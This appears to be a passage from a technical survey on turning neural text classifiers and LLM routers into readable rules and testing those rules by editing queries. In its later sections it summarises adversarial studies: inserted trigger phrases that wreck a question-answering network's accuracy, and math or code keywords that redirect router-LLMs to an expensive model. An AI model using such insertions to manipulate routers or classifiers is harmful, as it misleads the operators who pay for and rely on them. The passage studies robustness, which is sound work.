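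At each token, an attention head looks back over the text and takes a weighted average of information from the current and earlier tokens. Two numbers determine what an earlier token does to an output feature. The attention score measures how strongly the current token draws on the earlier one. The value score measures how much the earlier token raises or lowers the feature once the head draws on it. Friedman and colleagues derive three kinds of rule from these numbers:

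- A skip-gram rule needs one token and then another later on, with any words in between. Both scores are high. For example, one feature is active when "If" comes somewhere before "then".
- An absence rule has an exception. The feature is active for a pair of tokens unless a third token, a distractor, is also present. The distractor has a high attention score and a low or negative value score.
- A counting rule depends on how often tokens occur, because tokens that raise the feature compete with tokens that lower it.

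Absence rules are possible because attention weights always add up to 1, so a distractor can suppress a feature by taking weight from another token. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://", but not if "twitter" appears in the text. The value score is 0.119 for "://" and only −0.007 for "twitter". If "://" normally has 80% of the weight, it contributes 0.8 × 0.119 = 0.095. If "twitter" then takes 50% and leaves 40% for "://", the total drops by more than half, to 0.4 × 0.119 − 0.5 × 0.007 = 0.044, even though "twitter" itself contributes almost nothing.

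The input autoencoder has 24,576 features, so there are about 600 million possible pairs for each output feature. To find the important ones, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 earlier-token features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 current-token features with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by importance, measured using gradients on a small set of texts. The final description is a list of pairs joined by "or", so the output feature should be active if any pair matches.

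The skip-gram rules were tested on 100 features per attention head. Precision was the share of matches where the feature was active, and recall was the share of texts with the feature active that the rules matched. The approximation improved with more pairs, and around 100 pairs described a majority of features well. Ranking by gradients reached higher recall with fewer pairs, but at lower precision. Features in later layers needed more pairs and still had worse F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The first layer's rules are readable as they stand because each input corresponds to a token, but in later layers the inputs are features that also need explaining.

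The precision figures are probably too high. If the rules matched no text, Friedman and colleagues counted precision as 1, which inflates the figures for very short lists. They also compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts in which it was inactive. A random text is unlikely to contain both "://" and "com", so it rarely shows whether the rule needs an exception.

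Such exceptions were common. More than a quarter of features had absence rules even in the first layer, and the share grew in later layers. Of the texts that matched a skip-gram, 5% to 25% also contained its distractor. When Friedman and colleagues added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of such texts, the feature became weaker with each copy. They found only a few counting rules. One feature, for example, was usually more active when "games" appeared several times.

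### Why high-scoring words hide absences and counts

Integrated gradients gives an absent word a score of zero, however much adding it would change the output, because the word is already at its baseline value. Methods that remove words also miss this effect, because an absent word cannot be removed.

Suppose "how" indicates "number" unless the query also contains "did", so that F = how × (1 − did). In a query with "how" alone, "how" gets a score of 1 and "did" gets 0. In a query with both, "how" gets 0.5 and "did" gets −0.5. The output is then 0, so the classifier predicts another class and the query is not included in the "number" group. The aggregated list for "number" therefore shows a perfect score for "how" and omits "did". The resulting rule, "how means number", is wrong for every query with "how did".

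Counts disappear for a different reason. If a classifier responds only when "games" occurs twice, it computes AND on two copies of the same word, so each copy gets 0.5. Aggregation then merges them into a single entry for "games", and the list looks the same as if one occurrence had been worth 0.5. Short queries rarely repeat a word, so counting rules probably matter less for them than absence rules.

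Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, propose handling absences by computing a class's attributions on inputs from other classes. A word whose absence supports the class should then have a negative score wherever it occurs. They tested this only on images. They trained a network on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign example contained a coloured patch, then trained it not to rely on the patch when recognising benign lesions. It still classified only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch correctly, apparently because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. When they also corrected for the patch's absence, this rose to 43%.

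The extra attributions roughly doubled the computation needed for that experiment, and the amount grows with the number of classes. For query rules, the most useful starting point is near misses, which are queries that match a proposed rule but get another class. Words in these queries with strongly negative scores for the rule's class are candidates for an "unless" clause. To find counting rules, one can treat one occurrence of "games" and two occurrences as separate entries when aggregating.

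## Writing a rule set and measuring its agreement with the classifier

To classify queries with a ranked list of phrases and conditions, someone has to decide which phrases become rules, what happens when two rules match the same query, and which class a query gets when no rule matches. The rules then form a small classifier, and anyone can compare its answers with the network's.

### Turning phrases into rules

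A phrase's score shows how strongly it pushed the classifier towards a class, but a rule also has to be right about most of the queries it matches. The rule writer should measure a phrase's coverage and precision before turning it into a rule. Requiring at least ten matches and 90% precision is a reasonable start, though both thresholds depend on the size of the query log and the purpose of the rules.

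A lower threshold can give higher fidelity. Suppose "how" matches 100 queries that no other rule matches, the classifier labels 60 of them "number", and the default answer is "not number". Adding the rule "how means number" raises the rule set's agreement with the classifier from 40 of these queries to 60. But a person who relied on that rule would still predict the wrong label for the other 40. A higher threshold is better if people will read the rules one by one, but a lower one may be acceptable if the rules will only be run as a set.

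Rules often need placeholders instead of names, such as ENT in Murdoch and Szlam's phrase "written by ENT". For questions about films, they searched only for phrases that ended at a possible answer, and their rule list returned the name that matched the highest-ranking phrase.

A placeholder extends a rule to names that may never have influenced the classifier, so the rule's precision needs measuring again. It can also hide a spurious rule. "Did NAME play more" looks like a sensible pattern for yes/no questions even if the classifier responds only to "charles". Comparing the rule's precision on queries with and without that name would reveal this, if the log contains enough of both.

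### Ordered lists, unordered sets and anchors

The question "what year had the highest total number of visitors?" matches both "what year", which indicates a date, and "total number", which indicates a number. In an ordered list, the first matching rule determines the class. Murdoch and Szlam sorted their phrases by score, searched for them in order and returned the class of the first one they found. Their scoring method gives longer phrases an advantage, so these tend to rank above the shorter phrases they contain. This is useful when the longer phrase is an exception, as "not worth the money" is to "worth the money". Sorting by precision on real queries is probably safer, because the rest of the query can outweigh even a high-scoring phrase.

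An ordered list makes later rules easy to misread, because each one applies only when no earlier rule matches. If "total number" comes second, after "how many", its full condition is "contains 'total number' and does not contain 'how many'", and the fiftieth rule has 49 such unstated conditions.

In an unordered set, each rule can be read alone, but conflicts between rules have to be resolved another way, such as by voting or preferring the most precise rule. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) extracts rules from models that screen prompts for harmful content, and some of these rules include the conflict in the form "if u, despite v", where u and v are concepts in the prompt. A comparable rule for the question about visitors would be "if 'what year', despite 'total number', then date".

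An anchor is a rule for a single query, and collecting anchors from many queries gives an unordered rule set. By default, an anchor must preserve the prediction in at least 95% of the altered copies of its query. Many anchors may pass this test (the whole query always does), so the method should choose the one with the greatest coverage, as *A Sea of Words* (2022) explains. Computing coverage can be slow and requires a collection of texts, which may not be available, so the standard software chooses the shortest anchor instead, as *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) describes.

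According to *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022), choosing the shortest anchor is equivalent to choosing the one with the highest coverage on the altered copies, because of how the method generates them. This equivalence doesn't hold on a log of real queries, where "Charles" is shorter than "how many" but matches far fewer questions. Anyone who combines anchors into a rule set should therefore recount their coverage and precision on real queries.

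Either kind of rule set will contain overlapping rules. If one rule already maps "how many" to "number", then rules for "how many people" and "how many times" add nothing. A simple way to prune is to remove one rule at a time and restore it only if fidelity falls. In an ordered list, removing a rule passes its queries to the rules below, so fidelity needs measuring again after each removal.

### Fidelity in a worked example

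Suppose that a classifier labels 1,000 queries as NUMERIC or not NUMERIC, and that it calls 400 of them NUMERIC. An ordered list has two rules and a default:

| Rule | Matching queries | Classifier says NUMERIC | Classifier says not NUMERIC | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "how many" means NUMERIC | 250 | 245 | 5 | 245 |
| "total number" means NUMERIC | 40 more | 38 | 2 | 38 |
| Anything else is not NUMERIC | 710 | 117 | 593 | 593 |
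| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 876 |

The fidelity is 87.6%. For comparison, a rule set that always answered "not NUMERIC" would agree with the classifier on 600 queries, a fidelity of 60%. The two rules therefore remove 276 of the 400 disagreements that the default alone would leave.

The comparison with the default matters even more when one class is rare. If the classifier called only 50 of the 1,000 queries NUMERIC, a rule set with no rules would have a fidelity of 95%. The same problem affects published results. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* reports that its method had fidelities of 0.71 to 0.98 for one screening model on five datasets, compared with 0.34 to 0.71 for an older method. The 0.98 is for HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where always answering "harmful" might do about as well.

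Fidelity also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. In the worked example, the rules match 283 of the 400 NUMERIC queries, or 71%, and 283 of the 290 queries they match are NUMERIC, or 98%. Of the 124 disagreements, 117 are NUMERIC queries that no rule matches. The rules are reliable but incomplete, so the remedy is to look for more phrases in those 117 queries. Another list could have the same fidelity but match nearly every NUMERIC query and many others. Reporting both percentages for each class distinguishes these cases.

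All these counts should come from held-out queries, which were not used to find or choose the rules. Suppose 1,000 unimportant words each occur in four queries, and the classifier labels 40% of queries NUMERIC. For each word, the chance that all four queries are labeled NUMERIC is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. About 26 of the words would then have a precision of 100% by luck. On new queries, their precision would fall to about 40%.

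It is best to divide the log into three parts: one for finding phrases, one for choosing and ordering rules, and one for measuring the final set. With 1,000 held-out queries, a fidelity of 87.6% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so a smaller difference between two rule sets is weak evidence that one is better unless they are compared query by query.

### Length and fidelity

In the example, the default rule alone has a fidelity of 60%. Adding "how many" raises it to 84.0%, and adding "total number" raises it to 87.6%. The remaining NUMERIC queries probably use many different phrases. If each further rule matched 15 of them and was right about 14, it would add 1.3 points. Eight such rules would bring fidelity to 98.0%, but their combined gain would be less than half the gain from "how many".

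A longer rule set isn't necessarily more faithful to the classifier. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) compared four extraction methods on small networks trained on numerical data. On gamma-ray telescope readings, one method reached 87.4% fidelity with an average of 392 clauses (combinations of conditions). Another reached 91.5% with 7.4 clauses, and the paper's own method reached 90.8% with six.

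A rule set can also be too short. On an artificial task based on exclusive or, an ordinary decision-tree algorithm stopped at a single clause with 53% fidelity, little better than guessing, while the other methods reached 90% or more. The algorithm probably stopped because neither of the two relevant inputs was informative by itself.

### How hard it is to find the best short explanation

There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten phrases from 1,000 candidates, which is too many to try. A common-sense shortcut is greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the phrase that helps most. Mathematical results on how well this can work apply to the slightly simpler problem of choosing a small set of features that largely determines the class, without writing out the rules. A feature might be whether a query contains a given phrase.

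Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, measure such a set K by its global relevance,

R(K) = P[f(x) = f(z)],

where f is the classifier, x is a random input, and z is another random input that has the same values as x for every feature in K. If the set determines the class completely, R(K) is 1.

In the worked example, K could record whether a query contains "how many" and whether it contains "total number", assuming no query contains both. The classifier labels 98% of the "how many" group NUMERIC, so two random queries from that group get the same class with probability 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.961. The probabilities for the other two groups are 0.905 and 0.725. Weighting each group by its size gives a global relevance of 0.791, compared with 0.52 for an empty set. Global relevance is lower than the fidelity of 0.876 because it compares two random queries with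 each other, while fidelity compares each query with the most common class in its group.

Finding a small explanation is harder for one input than for the whole classifier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) compares the two cases for decision trees, which are already readable. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimal set of features that keeps the prediction for one input sufficiently stable. A set is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it, even if it isn't the smallest possible. When the explanation covers the whole classifier and is measured on a fixed dataset, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for any model.

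Adding a feature to K never lowers K's global relevance, so a search can start with all the features and drop them one at a time as long as relevance stays above the target. This shortcut fails for a single input because holding one more feature fixed can make the prediction less stable.

Koriche and Bounia proved a stronger result about the best set of k features. Their algorithm uses only the classifier's outputs and, with high probability, finds a set whose relevance is within ε of the best possible. The result covers all possible inputs, not only those in a dataset. The running time is polynomial in the number of features but grows steeply with k. The number of samples is proportional to c^(2k)/ε⁴, where c is the largest number of values a feature can take. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of samples by 16, and each extra feature in the explanation quadruples it if features are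 either present or absent (c = 2).

They tested the algorithm on small neural networks trained on nine datasets with 8 to 20 features. It found the best set of features in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for greedy selection, but the relevance of the set greedy selection chose was never more than 0.018 below the best. Greedy selection took a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes to choose five features on the datasets with times in the main results. On artificial functions in which features matter only in combination, greedy selection found the best set in 7 of 120 runs.

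The new algorithm isn't yet practical for the vocabulary of a query log. With about 60 features it took several hours, and its guarantee was no longer useful. The proof also assumes that features are independent, which "how" and "many" clearly are not. Greedy selection seems good enough for most rule sets, especially if the candidates include phrases as well as single words. "How many" is then one candidate, and the search can find it even if neither word helps alone.

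### Rule lists from an LSTM

Murdoch and Szlam extracted rule lists from LSTMs and compared the lists with the networks. They built three lists for each task, one from phrase scores adjusted for what the network later forgets, one from the unadjusted scores, and one from plain gradients. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on test data.

| Classifier | Yelp business reviews | Stanford film-review sentences | WikiMovies questions |
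|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Rules from adjusted scores | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Rules from unadjusted scores | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Rules from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

On Yelp, the rules from adjusted scores came within nine points of the LSTM, although each decision depended on a single phrase. On WikiMovies, they came within two points of the 76.2% scored by an earlier neural network that also read the articles. The lists built from gradients did much worse, with the largest gap on Yelp, where reviews average 160 words. Murdoch and Szlam point out that longer texts offer more opportunities for false matches. The choice of score may therefore matter less for short queries.

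The choice of score also mattered little for some questions about films. When the question named a writer and asked for a film, all three lists scored 88% or 89%, and the LSTM scored 88%. When the question asked for a film's genre, the LSTM scored 72% and the lists 65%, 42% and 21%. A likely reason is that an article about a film usually opens with the title, so one simple pattern can find it, while a genre can appear in many different phrases.

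All these figures measure accuracy against the correct answers, not fidelity to the LSTM. The WikiMovies list's accuracy differs from the LSTM's by 5.8 points, which Murdoch and Szlam describe as approximating the LSTM with less than 6% error. The list and the LSTM could disagree much more often than that, because they could be wrong about different questions.

The accuracies set limits on the fidelity. On Yelp, the LSTM was wrong about 4.7% of reviews and the best list about 13.5%. They disagreed on 8.8% of reviews if the list repeated all of the LSTM's mistakes and on 18.2% if they shared none, so the fidelity was between 81.8% and 91.2%. The same reasoning gives 63.5% to 88.9% for the adjusted rules on the Stanford sentences and 54.4% to 94.2% on WikiMovies. The WikiMovies range is so wide that we can learn little from it about how well the rules describe the network.

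A first-match list labels a review by the first rule that matches and ignores the rest of the text, which caused several errors. One negative review began "This is a great subject for a movie" and went on to say that Hollywood had squandered the opportunity. The list matched "is a great" and returned "positive". "Gets the job done", "happy ending" and "witty dialogue" caused similar mistakes. The LSTM classified all these reviews correctly.

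Some of the loss probably comes from letting one phrase decide the class, even when the phrases are well chosen. On the Stanford sentences, an older classifier that adds up evidence from every word scored 82.6%, about five percentage points above the best list. A rule set could also add up evidence by giving each phrase a score and choosing the class with the highest total. Such a rule set would be harder to read than a first-match list, since no single phrase would explain the answer.

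### Rules from transformers

Geng and colleagues' method, NeuroLogic, builds rules from a transformer's internal neurons and only afterwards connects them to words. They applied it to a DistilBERT network that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. For each neuron and class, they looked for the threshold t that maximised

purity(t) = share of the class's tweets at or above t + share of other tweets below t.

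A useless neuron has a purity of about 1, and a perfect one has a purity of 2. For each class, the researchers kept the 15 neurons with the highest purity and recorded which of them were above their thresholds for each tweet. A decision tree then condensed these patterns into rules such as "neurons 3 and 8 are above their thresholds, and neuron 11 is not".

Rules from the last of the six layers classified 80.58% of test tweets correctly, almost the same as the network's 80.59%. Rules from the first layer classified only 38.92% correctly. The last layer's rules have 114 clauses, which average four to six conditions each, depending on the class. The percentages again measure accuracy, and Geng and colleagues do not report fidelity for the tweets. If the rules and the network never misclassified the same tweet, they would agree on only 61% of tweets, although this is unlikely because the rules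 use the network's own neurons.

A condition on a neuron isn't readable by itself, so Geng and colleagues connected the rules to words by masking one word at a time and noting which words changed a rule's outcome. They recorded each such word with its position, such as "at the end of the sentence" or "after the verb". For sadness, the leading words were "sad", "depression" and "lost". Used as a keyword rule, the words had an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a published dictionary of emotional words. This is a clear improvement, but still a modest score for the readable version of the rules. The 80.58% figure is for the version written as conditions on neurons, which people can't read.

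*J-Miner* (2026) similarly combines a readable part with an unreadable one, but measures fidelity directly. It reduces a classifier built on a language model to a weighted rule over 16 variables that represent evidence in the text. A small network computes the variables from the text, and the rule computes the answer from them. A network of the same size, trained to copy the classifier without a rule, reached an average fidelity of 92.8%. Its fidelity did not differ significantly from that of the rule-based version on any task, so making the last step readable seems to reduce fidelity only a little.

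However, the variables may not always mean what their names suggest. When the small network's readings changed the rule's score, 86% to 91% of the changes moved it towards the original classifier's answer, depending on how the network was trained. Random reading errors would not favour that answer so consistently. The small network may partly have learned to predict the classifier's answer and fill in the variables to match. If so, high fidelity would overstate how well the named evidence explains the classifier.

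### Patterns that choose a language model

The regular expressions that Lu and colleagues used to choose a language model for each query also come from a network's internal features. Their method, RegexRoute, has five steps:

1. They took 16,384 sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and sorted them into 128 groups whose activity rose and fell together across documents.
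2. For each group, they gave the language model Claude Opus 5 descriptions of the features and some associated tokens, and asked for three regular expressions.
3. They ranked about 13,400 documents by each expression's matches and by the group's activity, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.
4. They showed Claude the results, asked for three more expressions and kept the best of the six.
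5. They trained a collection of decision trees to predict, from the 128 chosen expressions, how well each available language model would answer a query.

The patterns scored 0.02 points higher than the best neural encoder, which is best read as a tie. The lead disappeared when Lu and colleagues repeated the training with five random starting points and averaged the results. A method based on word and character frequencies, without any neural network, scored 75.70%.

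They also tested what each part of the method contributed:

| How Claude wrote the patterns | 32 patterns | 128 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Without information about the features | 74.68% | 75.67% |
| With information about the features, but no feedback | 75.68% | 76.16% |
| With both | 76.06% | 76.43% |

Information about the features helped, particularly when there were few patterns. But Claude's unaided patterns accounted for 2.2 points of the full method's 2.9-point gain over the best single model. Accuracy rose from 73.48% with one pattern to 76.06% with 32, but only to 76.31% with 1,024.

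RegexRoute is a good replacement for a neural router, but it doesn't explain one. Its patterns imitate groups of features inside Gemma, and its trees learn from records of how well each language model answered. The method never tries to copy a neural router's decisions, so there is no fidelity to report. Two routers with the same average accuracy may still send many queries to different models.

Lu and colleagues told Claude not to use ordinary English words, so the patterns mostly count things such as capitalised words, digits, punctuation and programming symbols, rather than phrases like "how many". Some of the 128 patterns are redundant. Five are the same expression for a capitalised word, and three simply count digits.

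The full method combines 100 or 300 trees, depending on the benchmark. Lu and colleagues also tried a single tree with at most 128 endpoints, which scored 75.17%. Its gain over the best single model was a little over half of the full method's gain. A person could trace each of the tree's decisions from the patterns to the chosen model.

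## Testing a rule by changing the queries

A rule can agree with a classifier on nearly every query in a log and still use the wrong words, because trigger words tend to appear with other words. For example, if "charles" occurs only in questions that begin with "did", the rule writer can't tell which word matters, even from a larger log of the same kind. The rule writer needs queries that contain one word without the other. If no user has typed any, the rule writer can make some up and run the classifier on them.

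Editing one part of a query and keeping the rest the same shows how the classifier responds to that change, which fidelity cannot show. A classifier as fast as RoBERTa can run 1,000 edited queries in less than three seconds, so nearly all the work is in writing good edits.

### Four edits and their controls

The table lists four kinds of query edit that test the rule "how many means number". Each has a control, which is an edit of the same kind and about the same size that uses only words irrelevant to the rule.

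| Edit | Edited query | Class if the rule is right | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the trigger | "athletes are not ranked?" | Usually not number | "how many athletes ranked?" |
| Insert it where it should not matter | "no matter how many, which year did she work on the most films?" | Number | "no matter the genre, which year did she work on the most films?" |
| Replace it with something similar | "what number of athletes are not ranked?" | Depends on how wide the rule should be | "how many runners are not ranked?" |
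| Keep only the trigger | "how many" | Number | "not ranked" |

Removing the trigger tests whether the prediction depended on it. If the classifier still predicts "number" without "how many", the other words were enough for that prediction. This result doesn't contradict the rule, which covers only queries that contain the phrase.

Inserting the trigger tests the rule more directly. It is a hard test because the query's other words may favour another class. In the example, "which year" favours the class "date". If the classifier still outputs "date", the rule needs an exception for such queries.

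Replacing the trigger with a phrase of similar meaning shows how wide the rule should be. If changing "how many" to "what number of" still gives "number", the rule is too narrow but not wrong. Keeping only the trigger tests whether it is enough by itself. This test needs the class of an empty query as a baseline, because if the classifier also labels an empty query "number", getting "number" for "how many" is no evidence for the rule.

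The quantity to report is the difference between the number of queries that change class under the trigger edit and the number that change under its control, measured on the same queries. For example, if removing the trigger changes the class of 70 out of 200 queries, the control changes 20, and 12 change under both, then 58 change only with the trigger edit and 8 only with the control. The net effect is 50 queries, or 25 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about seven points.

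Controls are needed because almost any edit can change some classifiers' output. In *When is Routing Meaningful?*, Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026) tested routers that choose among 11 language models, using five variants of each query: typos, synonyms, reordered clauses, a full paraphrase and added irrelevant text. One router was a language model prompted with descriptions of the 11 models. It kept its original choice for only 59% to 62% of the variants, and typos changed its choice about as often as paraphrases did. For that router, a trigger edit that changed 40% of the choices would be no evidence for a rule.

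Average accuracy can hide changes in a router's outputs. Lu and colleagues tested their router of 128 text patterns on misspelled, reworded, restructured and paraphrased queries, and its accuracy fell only from 76.43% to 75.62%. But accuracy stays the same when a router sends a changed query to a different model that answers it equally well. A test of a rule should therefore count changed outputs and ideally record how far the logits move.

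### Testing "charles"

The rule "charles means yes/no" comes from an attribution by Sundararajan and colleagues. Testing it involves both changing the name while keeping "did" and putting "charles" into other types of question.

For the first half, the rule writer collects yes/no questions that begin with "did" and contain a first name, then writes two versions of each, one with "charles" and one with another name, such as "did james oakley play more minutes than robert parish?" The other names should be about as common in the training data as "charles", since the network may treat a rare name as an unknown word. The control keeps "charles" and changes another word, for example "minutes" to "games".

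Suppose that 200 swaps from "charles" to another name change the class 6 times, or 3% of the time (95% Wilson interval 1.4% to 6.4%). This result would refute the claim that the classifier generally needs "charles" to recognise a yes/no question that begins with "did". The 6 changes would show that the name itself has a small effect only if the control changed the class clearly less often.

The result would not refute every version of the rule. "Did" may be enough on its own, in which case "charles" could push strongly towards yes/no without changing the class. The difference between the logits for yes/no and the runner-up would show this. Or any first name may be a trigger, in which case "james" would have the same effect as "charles". The rule writer can check this by replacing people with teams, as in "did chicago play more minutes than boston?"

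The second half tests whether "charles" leads the classifier to predict yes/no for other types of question. For example, "how many points did james oakley score?" becomes "how many points did charles oakley score?", and "when did ed sheeran get his first number one of the year?" becomes a question about Charles Sheeran. If none of 200 such swaps produced a yes/no prediction, the interval for the yes/no rate would run from 0% to 1.9%, and the rule "charles means yes/no" would be wrong for these types of question. If 60 of them produced one, and other names almost never did, the classifier would be following the rule, even though a first name is a poor reason to predict yes/no.

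Both intervals assume 200 separate questions. Trying ten names in each of 20 questions would also give 200 swaps, but much less information, because results for the same question tend to agree.

The original attribution could have been calculated correctly even if the swap gives a clear negative result. Integrated gradients compared "charles" with a zero embedding, while the swap compares it with "james", and the word can matter in the first comparison but not in the second.

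### Trigger words in the Neural Programmer

Mudrakarta and colleagues, who include two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, came closest to carrying out this whole procedure. They used attributions to find trigger words, judged which ones were irrelevant, and edited questions to test whether those words affected the network's output.

They mainly studied the Neural Programmer, the network that looked for the nation with the most gold medals by taking the first row of a table. It answers questions from WikiTableQuestions by choosing four operators in sequence and applying each to a column of the table. For example, "reset, reset, min, print" can find the lowest score and output the name beside it. Each choice sorts the question into one of a fixed set of classes, so the network works much like several query classifiers in a row, except that it also takes the table as input.

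Mudrakarta and colleagues computed attributions for these choices, using an empty question as the baseline and leaving the table in place. They then listed the main triggers for each operator. "Match marker" stands for symbols that the software adds to a question when its words match something in the table.

| Operator | What it does | Triggers |
|---|---|---|
| select | Keeps rows that match the question | match marker, many, how, number, or, total, after, before, only |
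| prev | Moves to the row before | before, many, than, previous, above, how, at, most |
| next | Moves to the row after | after, not, many, next, same, match marker, how, below |
| first | Takes the first row | match marker, first, before, after, who, previous, or, peak |
| last | Takes the last row | last, or, after, match marker, next, the, chart, not |
| reset | Returns to the whole table | many, total, how, number, last, least, the, first, of |
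| count | Counts rows | many, how, number, total, of, difference, between, long, times |
| mfe | Finds the most frequent entry | most, match marker, same |
| min | Finds the lowest value | least, the, not |
| max | Finds the highest value | most, largest |
| geq | Keeps values at or above a number | at, more, least, had, over, number, than, many |
| print | Outputs the answer | match marker |

Many of these triggers make sense, such as "largest" for max and "previous" for prev, but others are irrelevant. "Many" is no reason to move to the previous row, "not" is no reason to look for the lowest value, and "same" is no reason to choose next or mfe.

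**Keeping only the triggers.** Mudrakarta and colleagues ranked words by how often they had the top attribution in a question. They deleted all but the highest-ranked words from every question and measured accuracy as they let more words back in. Five items ("many", "number", "after", "total" and a match marker) were enough for over half of the network's final accuracy of 33.5%. The network also kept separate information about which columns matched the original question, so these five items were not its only input.

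**Inserting irrelevant triggers.** They next wrote phrases that contain irrelevant triggers but don't change a question's meaning, and added them before or after each question. For comparison, they added phrases made of words with low attributions. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent.

| Added phrase | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| "in not a lot of words" | 20.6 | 10.0 |
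| "if its all the same" | 21.8 | 18.7 |
| "in not many words" | 15.6 | 11.2 |
| "one way or another" | 23.5 | 20.0 |
| Control: "please answer" | 32.3 | 30.7 |
| Control: "do you know" | 31.2 | 29.5 |

Combining the four trigger phrases cut accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while combining the two controls cut it only to 27.1%. A question presumably counts as correct only if the network answers it correctly with every phrase, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger set. But the first two trigger phrases alone cut accuracy to 5.6%, so the number of phrases explains little of the gap. The controls are also shorter and more ordinary things to say to a computer, which may explain a little more of it.

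**Removing words.** In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operator `next`. Without "at", the network selected another operator and answered incorrectly. Mudrakarta and colleagues removed common words like this from all the questions the network had answered correctly, and accuracy fell to 28.5%, a loss of about 15% of the correct answers. They chose the words by hand because standard stop-word lists include words such as "after", which matters in "who ranked right after turkey?" The test could only lower accuracy because it left out questions the network had originally answered incorrectly.

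Irrelevant triggers can go unnoticed when they happen to lead to the right answer on a particular table, as they did on the medal table. When the network was given the same questions with altered tables that Pasupat and Liang had made, its accuracy fell to 23%. Nearly a third of its score therefore depended on accidental features of the tables, such as the order of the rows.

The network also chose operators when the question was empty. On average, about 36.9% of the operators it chose for a real question matched those it chose for an empty question about the same table. For 68 tables, the empty question produced "reset, prev, max, print", and the column names with the highest attributions included "rank", "gold", "silver" and "bronze". In this sequence, prev moves the selection back by one row and so drops the last row, which in a medal table is often the total. The network apparently learned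 to skip that row, and would also skip a real country in a table without a total. A rule that links a word to prev needs testing on tables where the empty question doesn't already produce prev.

Together, these tests are strong evidence that the words with high attributions affect the network's answers. They are weaker evidence for the individual rules in the trigger table, because most of the tests measured accuracy and not which operator the network chose. If "not" triggers the operator *next*, adding "not" to a query should make the network choose *next* more often. Accuracy would fall whether "not" led to *next* or to some other wrong operator.

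### The same tests on images and passages

Mudrakarta and colleagues ran similar tests on a network that answers questions about images by choosing among 3,000 common answers. It was right 61.1% of the time. It kept more than half of that accuracy when they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, and 44.3% of it when the questions were empty, since it could often guess from the image. The word "color" therefore added at least about 3.5 percentage points, but they didn't publish the exact gain.

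Replacing words showed how much of a question the network ignored. The network correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, and it gave the same answer when asked how spherical the bricks were or how fast they were speaking. The researchers then replaced the subjects of questions with ten nouns that consistently had low attributions, such as "tweet" and "childhood". The network's answer stayed the same for 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

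The insertion test is better balanced here than for the Neural Programmer, with three trigger phrases and three controls. Together, the trigger phrases "in not a lot of words", "in not many words" and "what is the answer to" cut accuracy from 61.1% to 19%. The controls, "tell me", "answer this" and "answer this for me", cut it to 46.9%. So about 14 points of the 42-point drop seem to come from adding any phrase at all, and the other 28 from the trigger words.

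The third network answered questions about a passage of text. Other researchers had found that an added sentence resembling an answer to the question could mislead it. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined 1,000 such additions, 508 of which had misled the network. They expected an addition to fail if it left out a high-attribution noun or adjective from the question. Of the additions that left out such a word, 63% failed, compared with 40% of the rest.

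One question, for example, asked where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product, and "Australia" had a high attribution. Adding a sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not change the answer, but adding one about Adelaide's rank in Australia did. The attributions therefore helped predict which edits would change the answer, though far from perfectly.

### Keywords that redirect a router

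A more recent insertion test concerns routers that send each query to either a strong, expensive language model or a weak, cheap one. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) examined two commercial routers and three trained on comparisons between models' answers. People judged some of these comparisons, and GPT-4 judged more of them. In most of the experiments, the strong model was GPT-4o and the weak one was a small model such as Llama-3 8B.

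The main router's choices on ordinary queries first suggested the rule that mathematics and code go to the strong model, whatever the difficulty. The router sent all the simple mathematics questions it was given to the strong model, although each needed only one arithmetic operation. It did the same with all the simple programming tasks, but with only 20% of writing tasks from another collection.

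To test it, they took queries about writing, roleplay and science that the router had sent to the weak model, and added keywords related to mathematics or code. They measured the flipping rate:

FR = (number of queries whose chosen model changed) / (number of queries)

The average was 98%. Since the original queries had gone to the weak model, nearly all of them now went to the strong one.

This effect is large, but Kassem and colleagues do not list the keywords, give the number of queries, or report any control insertions. A keyword can also change the task. If it turns a request for a poem into a request for a poem and a program, sending the query to the strong model may be reasonable. The router compares a score with a threshold, so a small shift can redirect many queries at once. In a related test, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of mathematics questions sent to the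 strong model from 100% to 0%. A control that inserted unrelated keywords, such as cooking terms, would show how much of the 98% comes from the mathematics and code keywords and how much from adding any words at all.

Newer commercial routers show a similar pattern on unedited queries. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six of them in 14 settings, on queries from 17 benchmarks. In 13 settings, the router's choice of model was clearly related to the benchmark the query came from, with scores of 0.36 to 0.79 on a measure where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The choice was at best weakly related to the query's difficulty, never scoring above 0.20 on a different measure that also has a maximum of 1.

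This fits a rule based on the kind of query, but it can't show which words or features are involved, because benchmarks differ in vocabulary, length and layout at once. Only editing the queries could separate the effects of these differences.

### The objection that edited queries are unnatural

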